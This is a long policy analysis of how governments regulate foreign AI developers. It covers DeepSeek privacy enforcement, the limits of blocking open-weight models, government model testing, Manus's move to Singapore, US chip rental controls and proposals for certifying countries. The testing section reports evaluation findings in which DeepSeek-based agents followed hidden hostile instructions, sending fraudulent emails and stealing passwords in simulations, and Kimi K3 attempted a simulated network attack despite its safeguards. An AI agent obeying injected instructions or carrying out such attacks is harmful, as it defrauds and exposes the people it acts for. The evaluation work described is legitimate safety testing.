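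Investigators found that DeepSeek had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without consent. Some of it, including the full text of users' questions, went to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company linked to TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it did this for security and to improve the service, but the commission saw no need for it to send the questions themselves.

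DeepSeek made several changes before the commission had finished:

- On 17 March it let users refuse the use of their questions for training.
- On 28 March it submitted a privacy policy in Korean.
- On 10 April it stopped sending new questions to Volcano.
- It added an age check, because its terms excluded children under 14 but nothing had stopped them from signing up.

The commission published its findings on 24 April. Korean law distinguishes "correction recommendations", for clear violations, from "improvement recommendations", for practices that may be legal but need work (The Asia Business Daily). A correction recommendation has the same force as a formal order if the company accepts it within 10 days, and the company must report on its progress within 60 days (Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025)). This procedure gave the commission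 a binding order against DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, without a court case.

Downloads resumed on 28 April, about ten weeks after they stopped. Christakis and Raj write that DeepSeek accepted the recommendations, but The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* says it accepted them only in part. The case closed on 27 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek*.

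Christakis and Raj point to the commission's reputation and the commercial value of the Korean market to explain why DeepSeek cooperated in South Korea and not in Italy. The commission had fined the Chinese retailer AliExpress 1.97 billion won in July 2024. In a case about the payment company Kakao Pay, it ordered the deletion of a model built on data sent illegally to China (IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*). A developer may fear losing a model more than paying a fine. But DeepSeek has not explained its choice, and the regulators' methods may have mattered as much as the threat of sanctions, since the Garante imposed its block after two days, whereas the Koreans negotiated for weeks.

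### Berlin turns to Apple and Google

Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek on 6 May 2025 to withdraw its app from German app stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the legal conditions for those transfers. The company did not comply. On 27 June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content.

The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) used two laws in the DeepSeek case. Article 46(1) of the GDPR requires safeguards for personal data that companies transfer to countries whose data protection the EU has not formally recognised as adequate, including China. Article 16 of the Digital Services Act lets anyone notify an online platform of illegal content. The platform must review the notice and decide what to do, but the notice is not an order to remove anything.

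Apple and Google still had the app in their German stores in January 2026. They had a reasonable legal reason to hesitate. Christakis argues that Berlin used the wrong part of the GDPR. Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, a "transfer" happens when one organisation passes data to another abroad. When a person in Berlin types a question into a Chinese company's app, the data goes straight to that company, so the transfer rules do not apply. DeepSeek would still have to meet the GDPR's other requirements, including the security rule that the Garante relied on.

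App stores are useful to regulators for enforcement because they can hide an app from a whole country within hours, and because Apple and Google have European subsidiaries that a court can fine. But the Berlin regulator was asking private companies to settle a disputed point of law, and one of them, Google, also sells a rival chatbot. If other German or European authorities sent notices based on different readings of the law, an app might be removed from the store in some countries but not others.

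Removing the app from Apple's and Google's stores would also not have cut off all access to DeepSeek. The Italian and Korean cases show that the website and apps already installed on phones can keep working. Some Huawei phones come with DeepSeek built in, so their owners don't need to download it from either store.

### Why every European authority could act

Unlike Google and Meta, which have their main EU offices in Ireland, DeepSeek had no main office in the EU and so no lead data protection authority. Each national authority could therefore act against it separately within its own territory. Christakis and Raj list inquiries, complaints or public warnings in 13 EU countries, nearly all within three weeks of the app's rise. In February 2025 the European Data Protection Board widened its ChatGPT task force to coordinate the authorities' work on other AI companies.

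Because DeepSeek had no European office, Italy could act within days without waiting for a lead authority. Ireland also sent questions in January, but a year later the outcome was still not public. If DeepSeek had chosen Dublin for its European headquarters, the Irish inquiry might have been the main one.

National authorities duplicated each other's work. DeepSeek, a small company, faced similar questions from a dozen of them, and it may have failed to comply in some cases because it lacked lawyers, not because it planned to defy the law. Each authority's order also covered only its own country, so Italy's block did not protect people in Spain.

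Several authorities resorted to warning the public. Luxembourg's authority told people never to enter personal or confidential data in DeepSeek's online service, and the Dutch authority warned that users who uploaded other people's data might be sending it to China without their knowledge. Authorities can issue such warnings quickly and with few resources, but the warnings only work if people see them and have another service to use.

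### Laws that require a local representative

If a company outside the EU offers services to people there, Article 27 of the GDPR requires it to appoint, in writing, a representative in the EU. Regulators and customers can then send complaints and legal papers to a European address. The representative can be a specialist firm and need not have any say in how the company handles data.

Greece enforced this duty successfully. On 21 May 2025 its authority ordered DeepSeek to name a representative, and within a week the company had appointed Prighter, a firm in Vienna. The breach was easy to prove and fix. But Berlin's dispute with DeepSeek continued for another month and ended in the notices to Apple and Google. The appointment made DeepSeek easier to contact but didn't make it comply. It also didn't give DeepSeek a lead authority, because a representative is not a main office.

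Article 54 of the AI Act similarly requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. The representative must check that the developer has prepared its technical documents, keep them for ten years after the model's release and give them to the AI Office on request. If the representative believes the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

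The duty has an exception that matters for Chinese developers. A developer that publishes a model's weights under a free and open licence needs no representative unless the model poses a systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations. R1 is built on DeepSeek-V3, a model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of one) and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token:

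6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

This is about a third of the threshold. Even with R1's later training included, the model would probably have qualified for the exception, although the Commission could have designated it as a systemic risk.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies without a Korean address to appoint a domestic agent. The duty applies to companies with total revenue of at least 1 trillion won, AI revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of a million Korean users a day. The maximum fine for failing to appoint an agent is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which a company could easily afford if it preferred not to comply. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

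Korea's privacy law is stricter in requiring a foreign company with a Korean business unit to name that unit, rather than an outside firm, as its representative. The requirement was added by an April 2025 amendment and took effect that October. It lets a regulator deal with people who work for the company and have something to lose in Korea. It doesn't help with a company like DeepSeek that has no Korean unit.

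### Where people use DeepSeek

Christakis and Raj conclude that regulation slowed DeepSeek in the West but not worldwide. Their figures on usage come mainly from Microsoft's estimates of DeepSeek's market share, published in January 2026:

| Country or region | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| China | 89% |
| Belarus | 56% |
| Cuba | 49% |
| Russia | 43% |
| Iran | 25% |
| Syria | 23% |
| Ethiopia | 18% |
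| Zimbabwe | 17% |
| North America and Europe | Low |

Downloads of DeepSeek's models also rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release, when regulators were most active. These were copies of the models, downloaded mostly by developers, so the figure is a poor measure of how many Italians or Koreans used the chatbot.

DeepSeek is weaker in the West than in some other markets, but that alone doesn't show that regulation is the reason. It did well where American services are restricted or unavailable, as in Russia, Iran and Cuba. It is free, which matters more in Ethiopia than in Germany, and it comes with some Chinese phones. Europeans could already use ChatGPT and other American chatbots, so many might have ignored DeepSeek even if no regulator had acted. Christakis and Raj discuss most of these explanations for its success elsewhere, but still attribute part of its weakness in the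 West to regulation. The estimates come from Microsoft, which sells competing products and banned its own staff from using DeepSeek's app.

A better test would compare DeepSeek's use in Italy before and after 30 January 2025 with its use over the same weeks in a similar country without a block, such as Spain. If use fell only in Italy, the block probably worked. South Korea would provide a second test, because new downloads stopped there and later resumed. A map of market shares a year later cannot separate a block's effect from those of price, language or distrust of China.

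### Copies that no block can reach

The Italian order stopped DeepSeek's companies from handling Italians' data. It didn't affect R1's weights, which anyone could download under a permissive licence. An Italian company could run R1 on its own computers or rent access from another host. Microsoft and Amazon offered copies of R1 on their cloud services within two weeks of its release.

This may be good for privacy. If a hospital in Milan runs the model on its own machines, its patients' data never goes to China, and the Garante can inspect the hospital. India's technology minister similarly said in January 2025 that Indian servers could host DeepSeek after security checks.

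Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, however, come with the weights wherever a model is run. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that companies can download a Chinese model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, whose buyers may never learn where it came from. For example, the American coding tool Cursor has its own model, which was built from a Chinese one. The committee's report, written jointly with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, is alarmed in tone because it argues for American alternatives, but the tracing problem applies to open weights from any country. By September 2025, according to Stanford researchers whom Christakis and Raj cite, developers had built 63% of the new adapted models on Hugging Face from Chinese originals.

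In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Under South Korea's earlier agreement with DeepSeek, the PIPC had obtained a Korean privacy policy and an age check, but neither measure could stop someone from using a copy of the model in an attack, nor could suspending the app.

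Governments can still control which AI models their own staff run. Following US Department of Energy rules, the University of Idaho banned DeepSeek, including downloaded weights, from department-owned devices in August 2025. A country where DeepSeek is used could impose similar rules on banks or hospitals, but it would have to enforce them one organisation at a time, and criminals would ignore them.

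### Testing a model without asking its developer

Open weights also help regulators, because a government can download the model and test it. The developer cannot refuse, watch the tests or quietly replace the version being tested. Britain's AI Security Institute could not test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before release without the company's consent, but it says it has tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

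The United States has published the most detailed results. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the programming and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The security results were worse for DeepSeek:

- With a common jailbreaking method, its most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
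- Agents built on that model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow hostile instructions hidden in their work. In simulations, they sent fraudulent emails and stole passwords.

In April 2026 CAISI tested V4 Pro on rented cloud hardware, using DeepSeek's recommended settings. It first reproduced one of the company's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. CAISI (2026) then used nine benchmarks, including two that outsiders could not have trained on, and put V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months.

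CAISI combined the benchmarks with a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates the chance that the model solves the task as:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then rescales the scores so that 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

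A single score hides large differences between subjects. V4 Pro got 97% on one mathematics exam, against 100% for GPT-5.5, but only 32% on a set of hacking tasks where GPT-5.5 got 71%. CAISI weighted five subjects equally. Giving mathematics more weight would have shrunk the eight-month gap.

Critics object that CAISI has a stake in the results of its tests because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI. When CAISI published the 2025 evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI's chart shows China falling further behind, while an index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady gap.

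This is a good reason to distrust Lutnick's summary, but a weaker one to distrust the measurements. CAISI chose its 2026 benchmarks before seeing the results and described its methods. It also published findings that favoured China. In 2025 it reported that an American model could match DeepSeek's best for 35% less money on average, but in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Other researchers can run most of the tests on the same weights, but not the private ones, which account for some of the largest gaps.

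Governments can share the work of testing a foreign model, as the American and British institutes did with Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. In 41 attempts to exploit browser flaws, it never gained full control, while the leading models did so about half the time.

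The institutes published these results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. They could run only a few tests because of how the company hosted the model, so the overall score rests on a single benchmark. Testing this Chinese model before release therefore had some of the same limits as testing a closed American one.

Waiting until a model's weights are published allows fuller tests, but it is then too late to prevent their release. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai published the model, and by then anyone could have downloaded a copy. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's hacking abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was released four months before GLM-5.2.

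## Moving the company or the data centre

DeepSeek did not have to move to stay beyond the reach of most European regulators, because it had no office in their countries. To escape strict rules that already apply to it, a company would have to move either its registration and staff or the computers that train and run its models. If enough companies did this, governments might weaken their rules to keep companies from leaving.

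### The race to the bottom, premise by premise

The fear of a regulatory race to the bottom rests on four premises:

1. Rules differ. One country requires developers to test advanced models, and another doesn't.
2. Moving is cheap compared with obeying the stricter rules.
3. Moving changes which rules apply.
4. Governments want the jobs, taxes and investment that AI companies bring, so they compete for them by weakening their rules.

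If all four hold, a government with stricter rules than its neighbours loses companies to them. Rules then drift towards the weakest, even if every government would prefer strict rules everywhere. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warns that avoiding safety rules could become a competitive advantage, although it names no developer that has moved to avoid them.

The first premise is true, since most countries have no rules for frontier models. Whether the second is true depends on what a company sells. Lancieri and colleagues contrast cars, which customs officers can stop at a port, with online gambling, which companies have long supplied from abroad to countries that forbid it. Companies can also supply access to an AI model from abroad, but the model depends on a data centre that may cost billions of dollars and take years to build.

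Governments can also make the third premise false by extending their laws. An American court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails stored in Europe to the FBI. Congress responded in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities with a warrant demand data from American companies wherever the servers are. Lancieri and colleagues think companies seldom relocate to evade a new rule, partly because they expect governments to respond like this.

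The fourth premise can hold even if no company moves, because a government may weaken its rules if it believes a company's threat to leave. According to Lancieri and colleagues, technology companies used the international race in AI to press California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to veto the broader safety bill of 2024. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. Outsiders can't tell how much the companies' pressure influenced his decision.

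### Offshore finance and its defenders

Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, compares AI with the network of trusts and shell companies that hides money from tax collectors and the police. He imagines a firm that wants to use a model without safeguards to produce misinformation for an election in a neighbouring country. Its holding company is in Bermuda. It licenses the algorithm from a firm in Ireland, buys training data from a country with weak privacy law, rents a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to Guernsey. Each country's regulators see only one part of the business, and that part looks legal.

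Nussbaum points out that AI systems, like money, cross borders almost instantly and are hard to find or seize. Jurisdictions within a country also compete for such business. Americans incorporate companies in Delaware, set up trusts in South Dakota and avoid taxes in Wyoming, so he doubts that AI laws in individual states would do much better.

In June 2023, he conceded that the best models belonged to large firms with a lot to lose, which is still true of the most capable closed models. The comparison works better for someone running a downloaded model, who needs only modest hardware and can leave when the police start investigating.

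An article from July 2025 on the website Human Progress argues that competition between governments would improve AI rules, just as a McDonald's serves its customers better when there is a Burger King across the street. It recommends Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador as "flags of convenience" for AI start-ups. As a warning to the United States, it cites the country's share of the world's registered shipping capacity, which fell from 50% in the 1950s to 0.57%.

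Competition can improve rules when the people who choose between them also bear the consequences. A start-up that leaves a country because permits take two years gives that government useful information. But a dangerous model may harm a hospital in a country that had no say in where the developer settled. The host country then collects the taxes while other countries bear much of the risk.

The article's recommendation of these four countries is also weak evidence that developers want looser safety rules, because it mostly praises their taxes, quick paperwork and infrastructure. Estonia, one of the four, is in the EU, so the AI Act applies there as it does in France.

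### Manus moves to Singapore

The clearest test of moving a company's registration is Manus, an AI agent that plans a task and uses software to complete it. According to a Chinese disputes lawyer's analysis published by Chambers, Xiao Hong's company Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, founded in April 2022, developed the early version, and a Singapore company with a similar name followed in about 2023.

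Manus launched in March 2025 and grew quickly. The American investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round that spring, and in mid-2025 the company moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and listed no offices in China. On 29 December it announced that it was joining Meta, in a deal that the press valued at $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

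China's Ministry of Commerce responded on 8 January 2026. A spokesman said that the ministry and other departments would review whether the acquisition complied with laws on export controls, technology imports and exports, and outbound investment, according to a translation by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. He also reminded companies to follow the rules on data transfers and cross-border mergers. Geopolitechs wrote that China might not punish Manus, because the company appeared to have left the country completely.

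An office that reviews foreign investment for security risks issued the decision on 27 April. The office operates under the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency. *China blocks foreign acquisition of Manus, orders transaction cancellation* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CGTN, says the office prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and required the parties to cancel it. The published decision gave no reasons.

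### The legal basis for China's order

The office works under China's Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, in force since January 2021. Zhou, a partner at the Beijing law firm JunHe, writes in the commentary *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) that the order was probably the first publicly reported ban under these rules on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector.

An American company was buying a Singaporean one, so officials needed some way to treat the deal as foreign investment in China. The Chambers analysis suggests how they may have done it:

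1. The Foreign Investment Law covers investment that a foreigner makes in China "directly or indirectly".
2. The Measures allow officials to review deals that give a foreign investor actual control of a business in fields such as key technologies and important internet services.
3. Manus began in China, and the same team carried the same product and technology to Singapore.
4. By buying the Singapore company, Meta would therefore gain control of a project with Chinese roots.

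This is a reconstruction, because the order doesn't explain how the law applied in Singapore, but its wording offers some support. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the order refers to the Manus "project" instead of a particular company, which suggests that officials were looking beyond the corporate structure.

The authorities have not published a finding that Manus illegally exported technology or data. China's list of restricted technologies covers some AI, but its entry on speech recognition and AI interfaces is limited to technology designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages. No public evidence shows that it applied to Manus.

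The parties had little chance to contest the order because Chinese law allows no appeal against a security review decision, in court or elsewhere. The procedure allows for questions, changes to a deal and conditional approval before the office decides, and the Chambers analysis infers that talks probably took place and failed.

China also had power over the two founders, who went to Beijing in March to meet regulators. Quartz (2026) cites a Reuters report that they could not leave the country afterwards. According to the Chambers analysis, The Wall Street Journal described this as advice not to travel rather than a formal ban. The Commerce Ministry said it was unaware of the matter.

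The move to Singapore did not protect Manus's sale to Meta, whatever combination of law and pressure decided the outcome. Tencent and other earlier shareholders bought Manus back from Meta, according to Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026), a Chinese news report. Some users had to back up and restore their data during the separation. Manus became independent again on 1 September, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. Later that month it was hiring a team to build products for the Chinese market.

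The United States has also disregarded where a company is registered. ByteDance, which owned TikTok, is registered in the Cayman Islands, but Congress treated it as a Chinese-controlled company and in 2024 ordered it to sell TikTok's American business or leave the market. ByteDance now holds less than 20% of the joint venture that runs the business. American officials published their reasons, and ByteDance could challenge the law in court, though it lost at the Supreme Court.

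Manus's move is poor evidence that developers relocate to escape safety rules. China's filing and testing rules don't cover services offered only abroad, so a company could avoid them without leaving Beijing. Foreign money and an American buyer are more likely reasons for the move. China used its power to change who owned Manus, not to make the agent safer, and its order didn't require any test of what the agent could do.

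### Renting chips outside China

Chinese developers have also moved part of their computing abroad, because American export controls stop them from buying the most advanced chips. As those controls tightened in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. According to National Law Review's legal commentary *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), an October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. But the rule did not expressly bar a data centre in Malaysia from buying the chips itself and renting them to a Chinese company.

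A developer in Beijing could send its code and data to Malaysia over the internet, train a model there and copy the finished weights home. Malaysia became the host country, but it had not made the rules that drove the work there, and the developer could leave with its model as soon as training finished.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, restricted such rentals in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A subsidiary elsewhere counts if its ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of those places. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts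 commercial recommender systems, which shops and social networks use to choose what to show people.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

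12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure, about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

A Chinese developer could still serve customers and do small training runs below this limit, but could not train a frontier model in any reasonable time. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second on the 16-bit numbers usually used in training. At 40% of that speed, 750 of them would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. Training DeepSeek-V3, which took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations, would then take about four months, and training a model at California's threshold of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years.

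Splitting a training run between several small clusters may not keep them outside the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres count as one if their operator links them to share resources and workloads as a unified whole.

### Who has to obey the American rule

The rule applies to chip exporters and to foreign companies that resell or hold the chips. A Malaysian operator that bought chips for local customers would need a licence if it later used them to provide Chinese customers with computing above the threshold. Operators already providing this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk losing access to future exports.

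A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. A similar licence requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved organisations, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore buy chips more easily than a Malaysian one, even if both serve the same customers and check them equally well.

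BIS has also warned that it will look for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or stricter controls on chips. A country that tries to attract data centres by applying little scrutiny now risks losing access to the chips they need.

BIS's legal authority is uncertain, because it had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that BIS appears to be claiming wider authority in the rule than it did before. BIS now says the 2023 rule always covered these rentals. If so, companies that followed its earlier advice may have been breaking the law for three years.

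A court might distinguish between the chips and the rental service. American law has long restricted what foreign buyers do with certain American goods, and the new rule can be read as a condition on the use of chips. That reading gives the rule a firmer legal basis than the June order against Anthropic, which covered access to models whose weights never left the company's servers.

### How a cloud provider would check a customer

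Suppose a company registered in Singapore asks a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, to rent it 2,000 H100 chips. That is more than two and a half times the threshold, so the operator has to find out who the customer is. Based on the requirements described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it could proceed as follows:

1. It asks who owns and controls the company, directly and through other companies, and where the ultimate parent has its headquarters.
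2. It asks who will actually use the chips. If the customer plans to resell the capacity to a developer in Shanghai, the rule treats this as indirect access by a Chinese company.
3. It adds up the computing that Chinese customers would receive there and at any linked sites.
4. If the total exceeds the threshold, it applies for an American licence or turns the customer down.
5. It keeps records of these checks and repeats them if the customer's owners or users change.

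The chip supplier must also look at those records. If the data centre can't or won't say who its customers are, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping anything. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier gains little by not asking.

Banks check their customers to prevent money laundering, and Nussbaum predicted in 2023 that governments would enlist large technology companies in the same way. An American rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 made customer checks part of some applications for chip licences. Applicants also had to list remote users in China, Russia and six other places.

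A Chinese developer's subsidiary in Singapore is easy to identify, and the rule covers it. The checks are easiest to defeat when the developer uses a company whose named owner is secretly acting for it, because every document the operator receives may be in order. Banks also struggle to detect such arrangements.

Large computing customers are easy to notice. Few companies want to rent 2,000 advanced chips, so an operator can take weeks to check each one. Developers that sell access to finished models have a harder job, because one customer can spread its use across many accounts. Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to make nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026). That averages about 1,160 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could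 make in a few weeks.

Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their electricity use. Electricity use is a useful check because a site that declares 500 chips but draws enough power for 5,000 may have under-reported its chips. Together with the operators' customer records, these disclosures could give Malaysia a good picture of who trains large models there.

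Neither government is asking whether those models are safe. An American licence depends on who the customer is, and careful safety tests don't help a developer get one. If Chinese developers return to data centres in China because of the rule, foreign regulators may also lose a chance to learn about their training runs.

### Data embassies

Some countries are trying to attract data centres by letting foreign law apply inside the centres. The idea began with government records. Estonia, worried about cyberattacks and invasion, keeps copies of important state databases in Luxembourg. Under a 2017 agreement, Luxembourg's authorities may not enter that part of the data centre without Estonia's permission, much as they may not enter an embassy.

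Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law would extend this arrangement to commercial computing. The draft, which the Saudi communications regulator published for consultation in April 2025, describes three kinds of hub. A private hub is only for a foreign government's use. In an extended hub, a commercial operator runs the data centre under a foreign country's law, with that country's agreement. In a virtual hub, a provider hosts customers' content under the law of an approved foreign state, whose courts could make orders about that content. The draft has no legal force, and a final law could change it.

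If a French hospital group rented space in a virtual hub under French law, a French court could order the provider to hand over or delete the group's files, and Saudi courts would be expected to help. The patients' data would keep much of the protection it had in France, and the group would still answer to its French regulator. People who move money offshore, by contrast, are usually trying to avoid the law at home.

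The arrangement would be more worrying if an AI developer could use it to pick a country with weak rules, or if each government assumed that the other was watching. A Saudi inspector might have no right to examine the model, and an inspector from the chosen country would have to fly to Riyadh. Saudi Arabia would also keep physical control of the site and could cut the electricity or send in the police. A foreign customer whose rights depended on a Saudi statute could do little if the kingdom repealed it.

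A data embassy cannot override American export controls either. Those controls apply to the chips wherever they are, so a data centre full of Nvidia hardware would need to comply with them whichever country's law governed the files.

### Why companies actually move

The best example of companies moving to escape controls comes from spyware, software that secretly monitors someone's phone or computer. In 2013 dozens of countries agreed to add it to their export controls, but some countries never joined and others enforced the rules loosely. The Atlantic Council studied the market from 1992 to 2024 and found that sellers repeatedly set up foreign subsidiaries to get round restrictions at home. The Israeli company QuaDream used a subsidiary to reach European customers after export controls limited its sales.

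These companies have small teams, their product is easy to copy, and their customers are often governments that don't mind where it comes from. A company selling hacking tools built on an open-weight model could probably do the same. A frontier developer depends on thousands of staff, huge data centres, investors and customers who care about its reputation.

AI companies' moves so far have had causes other than safety rules. Manus went where it could more easily find foreign investors and a buyer. Chinese developers rented computers in Malaysia because they couldn't buy the chips at home, and they would have had the same reason to go if every country had identical safety laws. Cheap electricity and government subsidies also influence where companies build data centres. In each case a government may lose some oversight, but weakening its safety rules would not bring the company or the computers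 back.

OpenAI's own behaviour lends little support to its warning that development will go where oversight is lightest. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept their headquarters in the state. This is only modest evidence that safety rules don't drive developers away, since SB 53 costs little to comply with and a developer that moved to Texas would probably still have to obey it if it served Californians. A law requiring months of outside testing before every training run would be a harder test.

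### Rules that follow the customer

That feature of SB 53 is the main reason a developer gains less by moving than the race-to-the-bottom argument assumes. Competition authorities have relied on similar rules for decades. In 2001 the European Commission blocked a merger between two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, that American officials had been willing to allow with limited changes. The companies came under European law because their combined worldwide turnover exceeded €5 billion and each had sales of more than €250 million in Europe, and moving their headquarters would not have changed those figures.

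A developer has less reason to move abroad to escape safety rules if its main foreign markets impose the same rules as a condition of sale. Suppose the rules cost a company $40 million a year, and moving to a country without them would cost $150 million once. If the rules apply only to companies based at home, moving saves $200 million over five years, for a net gain of $50 million. If the main foreign markets impose them too, and account for $35 million of the annual cost, moving saves only $25 million over five years, for a net loss of $125 million. The company could avoid the remaining $35 million a year only by giving up its customers in those markets.

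Market rules also change governments' incentives. Abolishing a country's safety rules would do little to attract a developer that had to meet Europe's rules anyway, so the country would do better to compete with cheap power, good universities or quick building permits. The EU AI Act already works largely as a market rule for general-purpose models, since its duties depend on offering the model in Europe.

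A company still gains from moving when a rule covers something it does before a sale. For example, EU copyright law may not apply to training in another country, and a model that its developer uses only internally may never come under a market country's rules. Market rules are even weaker against Nussbaum's misinformation firm, which sells to one political party in one country. The firm has no other customers to lose, and the party is unlikely to report it.

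## A proposal to certify countries instead of companies

A country where AI is sold can make foreign developers follow its rules, but it struggles to check what they do in their own countries. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that governments jointly judge how well each country oversees its own developers. Countries that met a common standard could trade freely in AI with one another. The others would lose access to those markets and to advanced chips.

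They call this approach jurisdictional certification. Most of the group were academics, and two worked at Microsoft.

### How the International AI Organization would work

The plan would create an International AI Organization (IAIO). The organization would write minimum standards with national regulators and developers, then examine each country that applied. To earn a certificate, a country would have to put the standards into law and show that it could enforce them. The regulator in a developer's home country would normally deal with that developer, much as national aviation authorities deal with airlines.

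The standards would cover civilian AI but not systems that governments build for their militaries or intelligence agencies. Trager and colleagues would start with threats to public safety, where they expect countries with very different politics to agree. Each country could still set its own rules on subjects such as privacy.

The IAIO could not fine anyone. Its certificates would matter because member countries would pass two kinds of trade law. One would keep out AI products unless every country involved in making the AI had a certificate. The other would stop exports of advanced chips and similar inputs to countries without a certificate.

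Members could also make enforcing these bans a condition of certification. Suppose Brazil is certified and a cheap model comes from a country that isn't. Brazilian businesses would like to buy it, so the government would prefer to leave enforcement to others. But if Brazil let the model in, it could lose its own certificate, and Brazilian AI companies would then lose their customers in every other member country. Unlike under most treaties, governments would have to make an effort to avoid punishing a cheat.

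Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. That is encouraging, but governments may accept trade penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

The trade rule that links members could also break the system if a very large market left. The remaining members would have to stop trading in AI with that market or drop the rule. Trager and colleagues accept that such a departure could reduce the agreement to a weaker, voluntary version, or end it.

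The chip ban needs fewer participants. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, each of the nuclear goods that exporters control has between six and 59 manufacturers. A few governments could therefore withhold the best chips from everyone else. The plan would hardly work without the United States, which already restricts chip exports for its own reasons.

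### Certifying the regulator, the model or the data centre

A government could instead certify every model separately. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out such a system for the United States, based on how the FAA approves aircraft designs. A developer would need permission before it trained a very large model. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on requirements and an experiment to test each one. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a card specifying how the developer could deploy it.

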